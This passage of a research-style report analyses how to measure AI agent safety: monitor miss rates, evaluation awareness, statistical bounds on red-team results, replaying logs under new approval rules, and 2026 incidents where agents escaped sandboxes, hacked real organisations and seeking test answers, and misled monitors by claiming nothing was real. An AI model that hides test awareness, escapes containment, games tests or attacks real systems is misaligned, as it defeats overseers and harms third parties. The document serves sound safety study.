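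Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, about 17% of "overeager" actions, and 7% of Apollo's attacks after the improvements. Anthropic may have changed the check between these measurements, which also covered different dangers. Anthropic says that Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that nobody should take 7% as the miss rate in real use. But less malicious actions may be harder to catch, because an agent that goes slightly too far can look like one doing its job.

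The method of generating attacks can have an even larger effect. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) changed only this method, keeping the tasks and deployment scenario fixed, and found that the same monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can change how the model behaves. When it does, the test results no longer predict what the model will do in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

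AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model that considers it almost every time may not be good at telling tests from real work. Still, if a model nearly always considers that it might be in a test, researchers have very few cases that show how it behaves when it doesn't.

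Models can recognize a test without saying so, so researchers can't solve this problem by discarding the cases in which a model mentions its suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an AISI test of the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

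There are two possible explanations for the newer models' better results on Siren. The first is training. 杨 reports that Anthropic's researchers think they may have taught the models to respect boundaries, through the examples the models learned from and the environments in which they practised tasks. The researchers have not fully established the cause and say other factors remain unclear. The second explanation is that newer models recognise the test more often and behave better because of it.

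Models' ability to recognise tests could account for the whole improvement. Suppose a model misuses outside material at Mythos 5's rate of 25.8% when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, its measured rate would be 4% of 25.8%, or about 1.0%, which is within the 0.6% to 1.6% that Anthropic measured for its newest models. The 96% comes from a different test, so the match is a coincidence, and it is extreme to assume that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. But the Siren rates alone don't rule out this explanation.

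Other evidence makes so large an effect less likely. The newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, which is odd if they suspected a test and wanted to appear obedient, unless they regarded looking as harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers real incidents during testing. It reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly said it believed it was in a simulation, but still took offensive actions after Anthropic edited the record to make this less plausible. At least for that model, the bad behaviour did not depend entirely on believing it was in a simulation.

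The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which complicates the usual worry that models behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised its success rate when the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it when the purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose.

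Siren's results may depend on what the models think it measures. A model that guesses the real purpose may stay inside the boundary more carefully than it would in ordinary use, while one that thinks it is being tested on hacking skill or persistence may reach outside more often. Siren's rates could therefore be too low or too high, and the error could differ between models.

The same finding affects how to interpret the experiment with stated rules. A prompt that lists six rules about the sandbox also gives the agent a strong hint about what the test measures, and part of the fall of 68% to 96% may come from that hint. Developers can state the same rules in a product, where they should still help, but perhaps less than in the test.

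The effects of training are also hard to separate from the effects of recognising a test. If Anthropic trained its models in practice environments that resemble Siren, the models may have learned to respect boundaries mainly in similar environments. They would then do well on Siren without suspecting a test, but still do worse in an unfamiliar setting. A comparison with behaviour in real use, like the one Hsu and Arnesen made, would help more than running the same scenarios again.

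### What carries over to deployment

Each of these tests held constant something that varies in real use. Trajectory Labs and Apollo chose the attackers, and a low success rate for attacks that hide instructions in web pages offers little reassurance to a company whose employees are easy to trick. Apollo's pilot also lasted only two weeks, and Trajectory Labs repeated each scenario only ten times, whereas criminals can work on a profitable target for months and use their own agents to make thousands of attempts.

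The tests were less varied than the headline counts suggest. Siren's 1,700 scenarios share 26 sandboxes, an average of about 65 scenarios each, and the 720 prompt injection attempts come from 72 scenarios. Ten attempts at one scenario are much less informative than one attempt at each of ten scenarios, so any confidence bound on the results has to account for the repeated attempts.

Tests also lose value as developers use them. Anthropic now runs Siren on every new Claude model before release and uses the results to decide what to fix. This is sensible, but future models will probably improve faster on Siren than on problems it doesn't cover. Apollo withholds some of its attacks, which is a good protection against this only while the developer doesn't see the withheld ones.

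The tests measured agents and automated checks, and none had a person approve the agent's actions. They therefore don't show how many of the failures a reviewer would have caught. A reviewer might have refused some of the actions that agents in Siren used to reach outside the sandbox, though the low catch rates for routine prompts suggest that a reviewer would not have refused many.

Siren's weakened sandboxes matter most for interpreting its failure rates. Anthropic made the boundary easy to cross, put bait behind it and removed the usual safeguards, which should make failures more common than in real use. To estimate its expected number of failures from a Siren rate, a company would also need to know how often its agents encounter a flawed sandbox with something useful outside it.

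Suppose a company runs a million sessions a year and this situation arises in one session in a thousand. An agent with a misaligned use rate of 1% would then misuse something in about 10 sessions a year, and one with Mythos 5's rate in about 258. If it arises in only one session in 100,000, the first agent would misuse something about once in ten years and the second between two and three times a year. Both frequencies for the situation are invented, because nobody seems to have published a real one. The ratio between the two agents is the same in both cases, so the test is better suited to comparing models than to predicting harm. But evaluation awareness puts that ratio in doubt, because a newer model that recognises the test more often would look better in the comparison than it is.

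## What test results say about the risk that remains

Red-team testers try a sample of attacks, count the successes and use the count to estimate how often untried attacks would succeed. Standard statistical methods turn such counts into bounds on a failure rate, and researchers have recently added methods designed for AI models. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but it is harder to know whether the tested cases resemble the ones an agent will meet in use.

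### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic reports that none of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models when auto mode was on. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to occur in 720 tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n.

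The 95% upper limit is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would have a 5% chance of producing no successes. At any higher rate, that chance would be smaller. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 720 independent attempts, the limit is about 3/720, or 0.42%, so the reported 0% is compatible with as many as 42 successes in 10,000 similar attacks.

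But the attempts were probably not independent, because Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If each scenario either always works or never works, nine of its ten runs add no information. The test then has only 72 observations, and the limit rises to 3/72, or 4.2%.

The right figure lies somewhere between these two, depending on how much new information each repeated attempt adds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports another prompt injection test, with ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. With safeguards on, 4.2% of attempts on Opus 4.7 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 12.4% of environments. If each attempt had independently had a 4.2% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 35% of environments.

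Ten attempts therefore exposed about three times as many weak environments as a single attempt would have. Across all the models and settings in that test where an attack got past the safeguards, the multiple ranged from about 1.2 to 7.8. If a multiple of three also applies to Trajectory Labs' repeats, its 720 attempts were equivalent to about 216 independent ones, and the limit is about 1.4%. The full range of multiples would put the limit anywhere from 0.5% to 3.4%.

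The 4.2% figure requires no assumption about repeated attempts at the same scenario. With 95% confidence, no more than 4.2% of scenarios like these would produce a success within ten attempts. The figure still requires treating the 72 scenarios as independent draws from a larger population, which is optimistic if their writers reused ideas.

Testing several models on the same 72 scenarios doesn't solve the problem, and it doesn't show that auto mode helped. Attacks on the three Claude models succeeded only about twice without auto mode, so even if it had no effect, no attacks would succeed about 14% of the time.

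### Nine misses in 52 real cases

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check missed 17% of real "overeager" actions. The 83% catch rate that the company gave in May appears to come from this test. The test used only 52 cases, so the check presumably missed nine.

An exact binomial interval gives the range of miss rates that are reasonably consistent with such a count. For nine misses in 52 cases, the 95% interval runs from 8.2% to 30.3%. If the true miss rate were 8.2%, nine or more misses would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30.3%, nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Auto mode might therefore miss anywhere from about one overeager action in twelve to nearly one in three. The interval includes the 11% miss rate from the experiment with paid testers, so the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

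The count of nine misses is an inference. Anthropic also reports that the check's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the same 52 cases, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so the company may have averaged several runs. If so, the count may not have been nine in every run, but running the same cases again would do little to narrow the interval.

Anthropic generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The check missed 5.7% of them, which gives a much narrower interval of about 4.3% to 7.3%. But the 52 actions came from real work, so a company worried about overeager agents learns more from them, despite their wide interval.

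Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the first stage of the check and to help compare versions of the check that received different information. A binomial interval assumes that the cases had no influence on the system under test. When they did, the measured miss rate tends to be too low, and the interval doesn't account for this error.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted the user's instructions as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The miss rate therefore depends on how often users give vague instructions.

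An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, deliberately tested this kind of case. It used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable level of risk was not, and evaluated 253 actions that changed something. The miss rate was significantly higher than 17%, particularly because auto mode doesn't monitor some file edits. Anthropic's design lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without going through the check, on the grounds that developers can review those edits later. Both results can be right because they cover different mixes of cases.

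### Failures missing from the counts

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those actions are probably subtler, and the check may also miss a larger share of them. Collecting more cases in the same way would narrow the interval but not correct this bias.

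*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) describes the same problem in company security logs. A safeguard records only the attacks it detects. If it stops 70% of attacks and never detects the other 30%, its log contains almost no failures, and an estimate of its success rate based on that log will be close to 100%.

Shaffer and Voicu start with experts' estimates of how well the safeguard works, expressed as a probability distribution, and update the distribution with each recorded success and failure. They expect the experts' knowledge of blind spots to keep the estimate from rising too far. This works for a while, but thousands of biased log entries will eventually outweigh any fixed expert estimate.

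A better remedy is to plant the failures, so that the tester knows how many there are. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into coding records, and the experiment with paid testers showed each of them one dangerous command. This let the researchers count misses that would have gone unnoticed in ordinary work. However, planted attacks test a safeguard only against the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant, so Shaffer and Voicu treat results from automated attack simulations as an upper limit on a safeguard's effectiveness against known techniques.

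### Many attempts at the same target

An attacker who fails once can try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The formula predicts a higher success rate after 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 than Anthropic reported, though rounding alone could explain that gap. Rounding can't explain the larger gaps in two other sets of results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports one set, from an earlier benchmark by Gray Swan. The Opus 4.8 system card reports the other, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system card figures in the table are for models with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards.

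| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.7, computer use | 0.46% | 200 | 60% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The formula overestimates in every row, most likely because some targets are much easier than others. The computer-use test, which had 14 test cases with 200 attempts at each, shows this clearly. The published single-attempt rates match whole numbers of successes out of the 2,800 total attempts, and Opus 4.7's rate of 0.46% is 13 successes. Attacks succeeded in only one of the 14 cases, so all 13 successes must have come from its 200 attempts, a success rate of about 6.5%. All 2,600 attempts at the other cases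 failed.

The attempts weren't independent either, because the attacker adapted as it went. Adaptation should push the success rate above the formula's prediction. Since the reported rates are lower, the differences between targets must have outweighed the effect of adaptation.

These differences don't affect the expected number of successes, which is needed to estimate expected damage and equals the average rate multiplied by the number of attempts. The formula also works if each attempt is a random draw from all the targets, as might roughly be the case when agents read web pages planted by many unrelated attackers. It overestimates when one attacker keeps trying a single target, because most targets that have resisted 50 attempts are hard ones.

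Fourteen test cases are too few to measure any of this precisely. One success among 14 gives an exact interval of 0.2% to 34% for the success rate. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt success rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 50% to 57.1%, but only because one test case went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

Combining the probabilities of weaknesses within a system can mislead in the same way. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of fifteen flaws in one software component, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. Assuming the flaws are independent gives about a 26% chance that attackers exploit at least one. But if attackers would exploit either all of them or none, the chance is only 2%, so the assumption overstates it by a factor of about thirteen.

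Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single rate with a distribution of rates. They make a limited number of attempts at each harmful request, fit a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the success rates, and use it to predict the result of many more attempts. One version of their formula is

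A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where A(n) is the measured success rate after n attempts, A(N) is the predicted rate after N attempts, and α comes from the fitted distribution. A smaller α means that extra attempts help the attacker less.

The Opus 4.5 results roughly illustrate the formula. The chance that the attacker had still not succeeded fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, which is about 56% of the earlier figure. Under the formula, every tenfold increase in attempts reduces this chance by the same proportion, so it would be about 21% after 1,000 attempts, for a success rate of 79%. A proper fit would need the results for each target, which The Decoder doesn't give.

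Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that one attack method was less likely than another to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to have succeeded by the fifteenth. A company that compares safeguards using single attempts may therefore choose the wrong one.

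Their model still assumes that a request's chance of success stays the same across attempts and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from failure violates both assumptions. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values are specific to one set of requests and one attack, and may change if either does.

### Behaviours that appear only once

Software engineers had a similar problem long before AI agents. When an automated tester, or fuzzer, runs for a week and finds no vulnerability, they have to decide how much risk is left. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology. An ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. The best clue is the number of species seen exactly once. If there are many, the ecologist has probably missed many others.

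In software testing, each input takes the place of an insect, and the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it follows through the program's code, takes the place of a species. The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour as

U = f₁/n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once.

A companion paper, *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), applies this to a test that has found no errors. A path that ends in an error counts as a different species from the same path without one. The first error would therefore be a new species, so the chance of finding an error on the next input can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. In Böhme's example, a client wants the chance of finding an error to be below one in 100 million. If just one behaviour had appeared only once, the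 tester would need at least 100 million inputs to reach that target.

For errors alone, the rule of three often gives a lower figure than Good-Turing, because 3/n is smaller than f₁/n whenever more than three behaviours have appeared only once. Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether to keep testing, because if f₁ remains high, new kinds of behaviour are still appearing in the tests. However, Good-Turing gives an estimate rather than a 95% limit, and when f₁ is zero it estimates the risk as zero, which no finite number of tests can establish.

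Ecologists can also estimate the total number of species by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number they have seen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. This total may not be meaningful for software vulnerabilities. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. He bases this on results from the theory of computation, including the proof that no program can decide in general whether another program will halt. He recommends relying on fast repairs and resilient systems.

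This objection largely doesn't apply to Good-Turing, which doesn't require the total number of vulnerabilities. A program could have an unlimited number of vulnerabilities and still have only a tiny chance of revealing one on the next random input. That is less reassuring when there is an attacker, whose inputs are not random.

Some engineers doubt that tests justify such extrapolation. Böhme quotes Rushby, who argued in 1992 that an engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical systems behave continuously. Software doesn't, so a test provides information only about the sequence of steps it examined. Böhme replies that modern statistical methods don't need continuity, but they do need the tests to be a fair sample. The best fuzzers deliberately sample unfairly, by keeping the inputs that revealed something new and generating variations on them.

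A fuzzer that learns from its results becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs, so its early failures to find the error make it look rarer than it is. Böhme calls this adaptive bias. His 2018 study ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that estimators of the remaining risk worked reasonably well despite the bias. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, and proposed new estimators to correct for this.

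An automated red team that improves its attacks after each attempt has the same bias. None of the agent test results described so far include the number of kinds of behaviour or failure that appeared exactly once, which a Good-Turing estimate requires. A tester could easily record this number if there were a sensible way to decide when two failures are of the same kind.

The method also depends on recognising failures, so its statistical guarantee covers only the kinds the test can detect. Böhme notes that a fuzzer can trigger an attack that gains extra privileges without any tool detecting it. For agents, the test may miss a subtle change to a project's code.

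### Forecasts of rare failures

The rule of three treats all harmless answers alike, even if the model came close to giving a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a test by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a query that received a safe answer in its only test could still have a 0.3% chance of producing a harmful one.

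Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores in the test. They found that these scores rise roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries increases. By extending the line, they predict how dangerous the worst query will be among many times more queries. For the chance that at least one of n different queries causes harm, they use

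1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which allows every query to have its own probability.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst single query, their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. Across all the test sizes, however, the average error for the worst query was about 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. A forecast with errors this large is useful as a warning but gives little support to a claim that risk is below a precise level.

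The forecasts also rely on the test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. For misuse, Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. Their method depends heavily on the ten highest scores, so it may forecast poorly if the test happened to miss the most dangerous type of query.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities from the chance of a specific harmful answer or keyword, because sampling thousands of answers to each query takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured harmful answers more generally with less computation. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sampled from that version and corrected for the difference in how likely the two versions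 are to give each answer. If the original model is a hundredth as likely as the unsafe one to give a particular harmful answer (an invented ratio), that answer counts as one hundredth of a harmful answer.

This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

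Angell and colleagues also show that testing a model with one answer per request can greatly understate how many requests it may eventually answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models. With one answer per request, one model responded harmfully to 1.6% of them, but after 10,000 answers per request it had given at least one harmful response to 74%. Another model also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so the difference between these two models appeared only with repeated sampling.

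Even an accurate figure for one request applies to little more than that wording. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. They could still forecast average and worst-case risk on new requests by combining estimates from many requests. The method requires an automated judge to identify harm, as well as access to the model's internal workings and the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Outside testers of commercial products usually lack that access.

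Most of these results concern a model's answers to individual queries. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a harmful step can depend on files and error messages the agent read much earlier. Running the same long task thousands of times to estimate one probability would be expensive, and nobody seems to have shown that the forecasts are as accurate for sandboxed agents as they are for individual queries.

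### Very low failure rates and attackers who choose

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little testing alone can demonstrate about highly reliable software. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing and nothing else is known about it. If every possible failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about one half. To have even odds of running for a billion hours without failing, it would need to have already run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

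By the same reasoning, after 720 independent attempts without a success, the odds of at least one success in the next 720 are roughly even. To bring the 95% limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million independent attempts without a success. They could run many of them in parallel, but writing three million different scenarios would be much harder. They would also have to start again after each change that could affect the result, such as a new model. A claim that failures are rarer than this has to rely partly on other evidence, such as the design of the sandbox.

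All of these calculations assume that future attacks come from the same population as the tests, but real attackers look for attacks that work. In the computer-use test, attempts on Opus 4.7 succeeded 0.46% of the time on average, but an attacker who found the one weak case would succeed about once in 15 attempts. A larger sample would measure the average more precisely, but the average would still understate this attacker's chances.

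Willison (2026) similarly writes that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05% if the attempts had been independent draws from the attacks a system will face. Willison thinks models have become much harder to attack, but he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

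Defenders can learn as well. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when repeated testing and repair eventually block every attack. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and in each round of testing every unrepaired one has at least a probability ε of discovery. If every repair works and later changes never undo it, the chance that any attack remains after t rounds is at most

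N(1 − ε)^t.

This shrinks towards zero however small ε is, but the time it takes depends far more on ε than on N. Squaring the number of possible attacks at most roughly doubles the number of rounds needed, while making the hardest attack a hundred times harder to discover can multiply it by a hundred. A defender should therefore worry more about whether the tests have any real chance of finding the most obscure attacks than about how many attacks exist.

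The assumption that repairs last is already doubtful for auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo found that it missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. The number of possible attacks also grows as agents gain tools and work on longer tasks. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the number grows, the defender may eventually block each attack yet always leave some other attack open. A persistent attacker needs to try only one attack while it is still open.

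## Logs and incident reports

Red-team testers choose the attacks and tasks, whereas logs record what agents did with the instructions, files and network connections they actually had. Companies that run agents usually keep some logs already. Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed and decided to publish. But both logs and incident reports describe what happened under the safeguards in force at the time, and a company that wants to review its agents less needs to know what would happen under different ones.

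### Replaying old runs under a new rule

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how far a log can help with this. In its setting, a monitor (a second model) scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and an approval rule decides what happens next. A pass-all rule runs every action. A stopping rule ends the run at the first action that scores above a threshold, while a retry rule refuses that action and lets the agent try something else. To assess a new rule, a company applies it to the recorded scores and looks for the first action on which the old and new rules disagree.

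Their toy example is a run of four actions, logged under a pass-all rule, with invented scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new rule with a threshold of 0.94 would let the first two through and block the third. Up to that point, the log shows exactly what would have happened. After it, there are three gaps:

- The cost of stopping is unknown, because no run in the log ever stopped. The company has to declare how it values an unfinished task.
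- The stop may or may not have prevented the harm. Harm at the second action comes too early for the rule to prevent, while harm at the fourth would never have occurred.
- If the rule allows a retry, the agent would be responding to a refusal that appears nowhere in the log.

The last gap is the most serious. Let q₀ be the share of runs that the log already settles as harmful under the new rule, m the share it leaves open, and p the rate of harm among the open runs. The overall rate of harm is then

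q = q₀ + m × p.

The log supplies q₀ and m but not p, so q could be anywhere from q₀ to q₀ + m.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 7,200 logged runs of an agent working in a sandbox. They counted a run as harmful if the agent broke the sandbox's declared policy, and about 34% of the runs were harmful. They considered two retry rules and decided in advance to approve a rule only if, under it, at most 25% of runs were harmful and at least 37% completed the task.

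| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the rule blocks something | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, after rerunning the open cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm when the rule ran live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |

Both ranges from the log include 25%, so the log was not enough to decide either question. More runs of the same kind would not have helped, because the width of the ranges comes from the open cases and depends little on sample size. Rule 2 might even have been worse than no rule, if refusals had led the agent to do something more harmful.

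The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before every high-scoring action. They restored those states only in the runs the log left open, and ran the agent onwards from there. About a third of rule 1's open runs ended in harm, and about a sixth of rule 2's, according to the formula above. The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests of both rules, with 15% as many calls to the agent. They needed half as many calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

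Reading the log as if each refusal ended the run puts rule 1's harm at 24.45%, just inside the limit, but the live figure was 28.8%. A company can easily make the same mistake with a sandbox by counting each blocked command as a prevented harm. An agent whose command is blocked usually gets an error message and tries something else.

### What the log has to contain

Many logs record only whether a run ended badly, which isn't enough to assess a stopping rule. If the rule would have stopped a harmful run partway, an assessor who doesn't know when the harm occurred has to allow for the possibility that it occurred before the stop.

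Zhao and colleagues used 300 runs to measure how much weaker a safety guarantee becomes when logs don't record when harm occurred. With harm recorded at every step, they could certify at 95% confidence that a stopping rule would keep harm to at most 6.4% of runs. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify from the same runs, with the same agent and rule, was 15.9%. Collecting more logs of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because they would also lack the timing.

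Replay also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't anticipate the new rule. When the researchers announced a rule in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 runs, more often than the replay predicted. When they switched to a new model, it reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log could not be used to predict the rule's effect on it. A log may therefore lose its value for replay whenever the developer replaces the model. Replay also works less well on longer tasks. As runs lengthened to 40 steps, the share in which a retry rule would never have intervened fell from 77% to 57%.

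These experiments used models from one family, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, and none of the agents were trying to avoid oversight. The logical limits don't depend on these conditions, but the close match between reruns and live results might.

Companies can learn much about a stricter rule from logs made under a permissive one, and Zhao and colleagues advise them to log under the most permissive rule that is safe. Logs are less useful for judging a change to a looser rule, such as replacing permission prompts with a sandbox. The actions that people refused when prompts were in place never ran, so the logs don't show what those actions would have done.

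A team that has already stopped asking people to approve commands can replay an automated check on its logs to see which harms the check would have stopped. It can't replay a human reviewer this way, because a person may refuse a command once and approve it later, so nobody can recompute their decisions from the record.

### Searching transcripts for past incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model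 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, which require breaking into a simulated machine and retrieving hidden data.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is the rate at which the search detected incidents, and it can be lower than the rate at which they occurred:

detected rate = true rate × share of incidents the search finds

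The last term soon proved to be less than one. In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and sent 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

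The four incidents involved seven runs. With the new denominator of 481 million runs, the rate is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the earlier figure. Neither rate measures the chance that an agent with open internet access does something harmful, because most of the 481 million runs presumably had no such access, and in the 141,006 runs access was only possible.

Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the second search worked, but four is a small number. A search with a 47% chance of finding each incident, independently of the others, would find all four about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a search that misses about half. The four were also probably easier than average to find, since people had already found them by other means. Examining a random sample of the 98% of transcripts that the first pass set aside would better show what it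 missed.

### When the transcript misleads its readers

Agents' transcripts include the reasoning that the model wrote as it worked, and this reasoning misled Anthropic. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September and now thinks the models were biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

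The revision came partly from restarting the models midway through the incident transcripts with edited evidence, much as Zhao and colleagues restarted theirs from saved states. One research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, which the July account treated as encouraging. In most of the reruns, the model continued the attack. A log records only one of several possible outcomes, and the one recorded here may have been lucky.

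Automated reviewers can also be misled by a model's explanations, so a log of its actions is safer evidence. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact. They missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's view that nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacks even in situations where it says, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

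### Three assumptions that failed

The incidents of 2026 can look like one story about agents escaping, but they involved different failures.

In Anthropic's four incidents, the test environments were assumed to have no internet access, and the models were told this in their prompts. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional. The models did not have to break out of the sandbox to reach the internet. An inspection of the sandbox's design would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in its setup.

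The OpenAI case is the only one of these in which agents defeated a boundary that was supposed to hold. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes that agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems began looking for a way onto the internet around April and had found one by late May. They used previously unknown flaws in the software that handled the only outbound traffic they were allowed. They later broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to a test.

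*Incident Report*, from the UK institute AISI, describes an exercise run 122 times with seven models, in virtual machines with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. No agent broke out of its virtual machine or tried to, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The exercise relied on agents using the internet only for their task. AISI had accepted the risk that they wouldn't with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

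The claim that an agent cannot get out of its sandbox was therefore false at OpenAI. It was true at AISI, but this did not limit the damage, because the agents were already allowed to contact almost anyone. In Anthropic's tests, the claim might have been true of the sandbox as designed, but the tests never used that sandbox.

### Numerators without denominators

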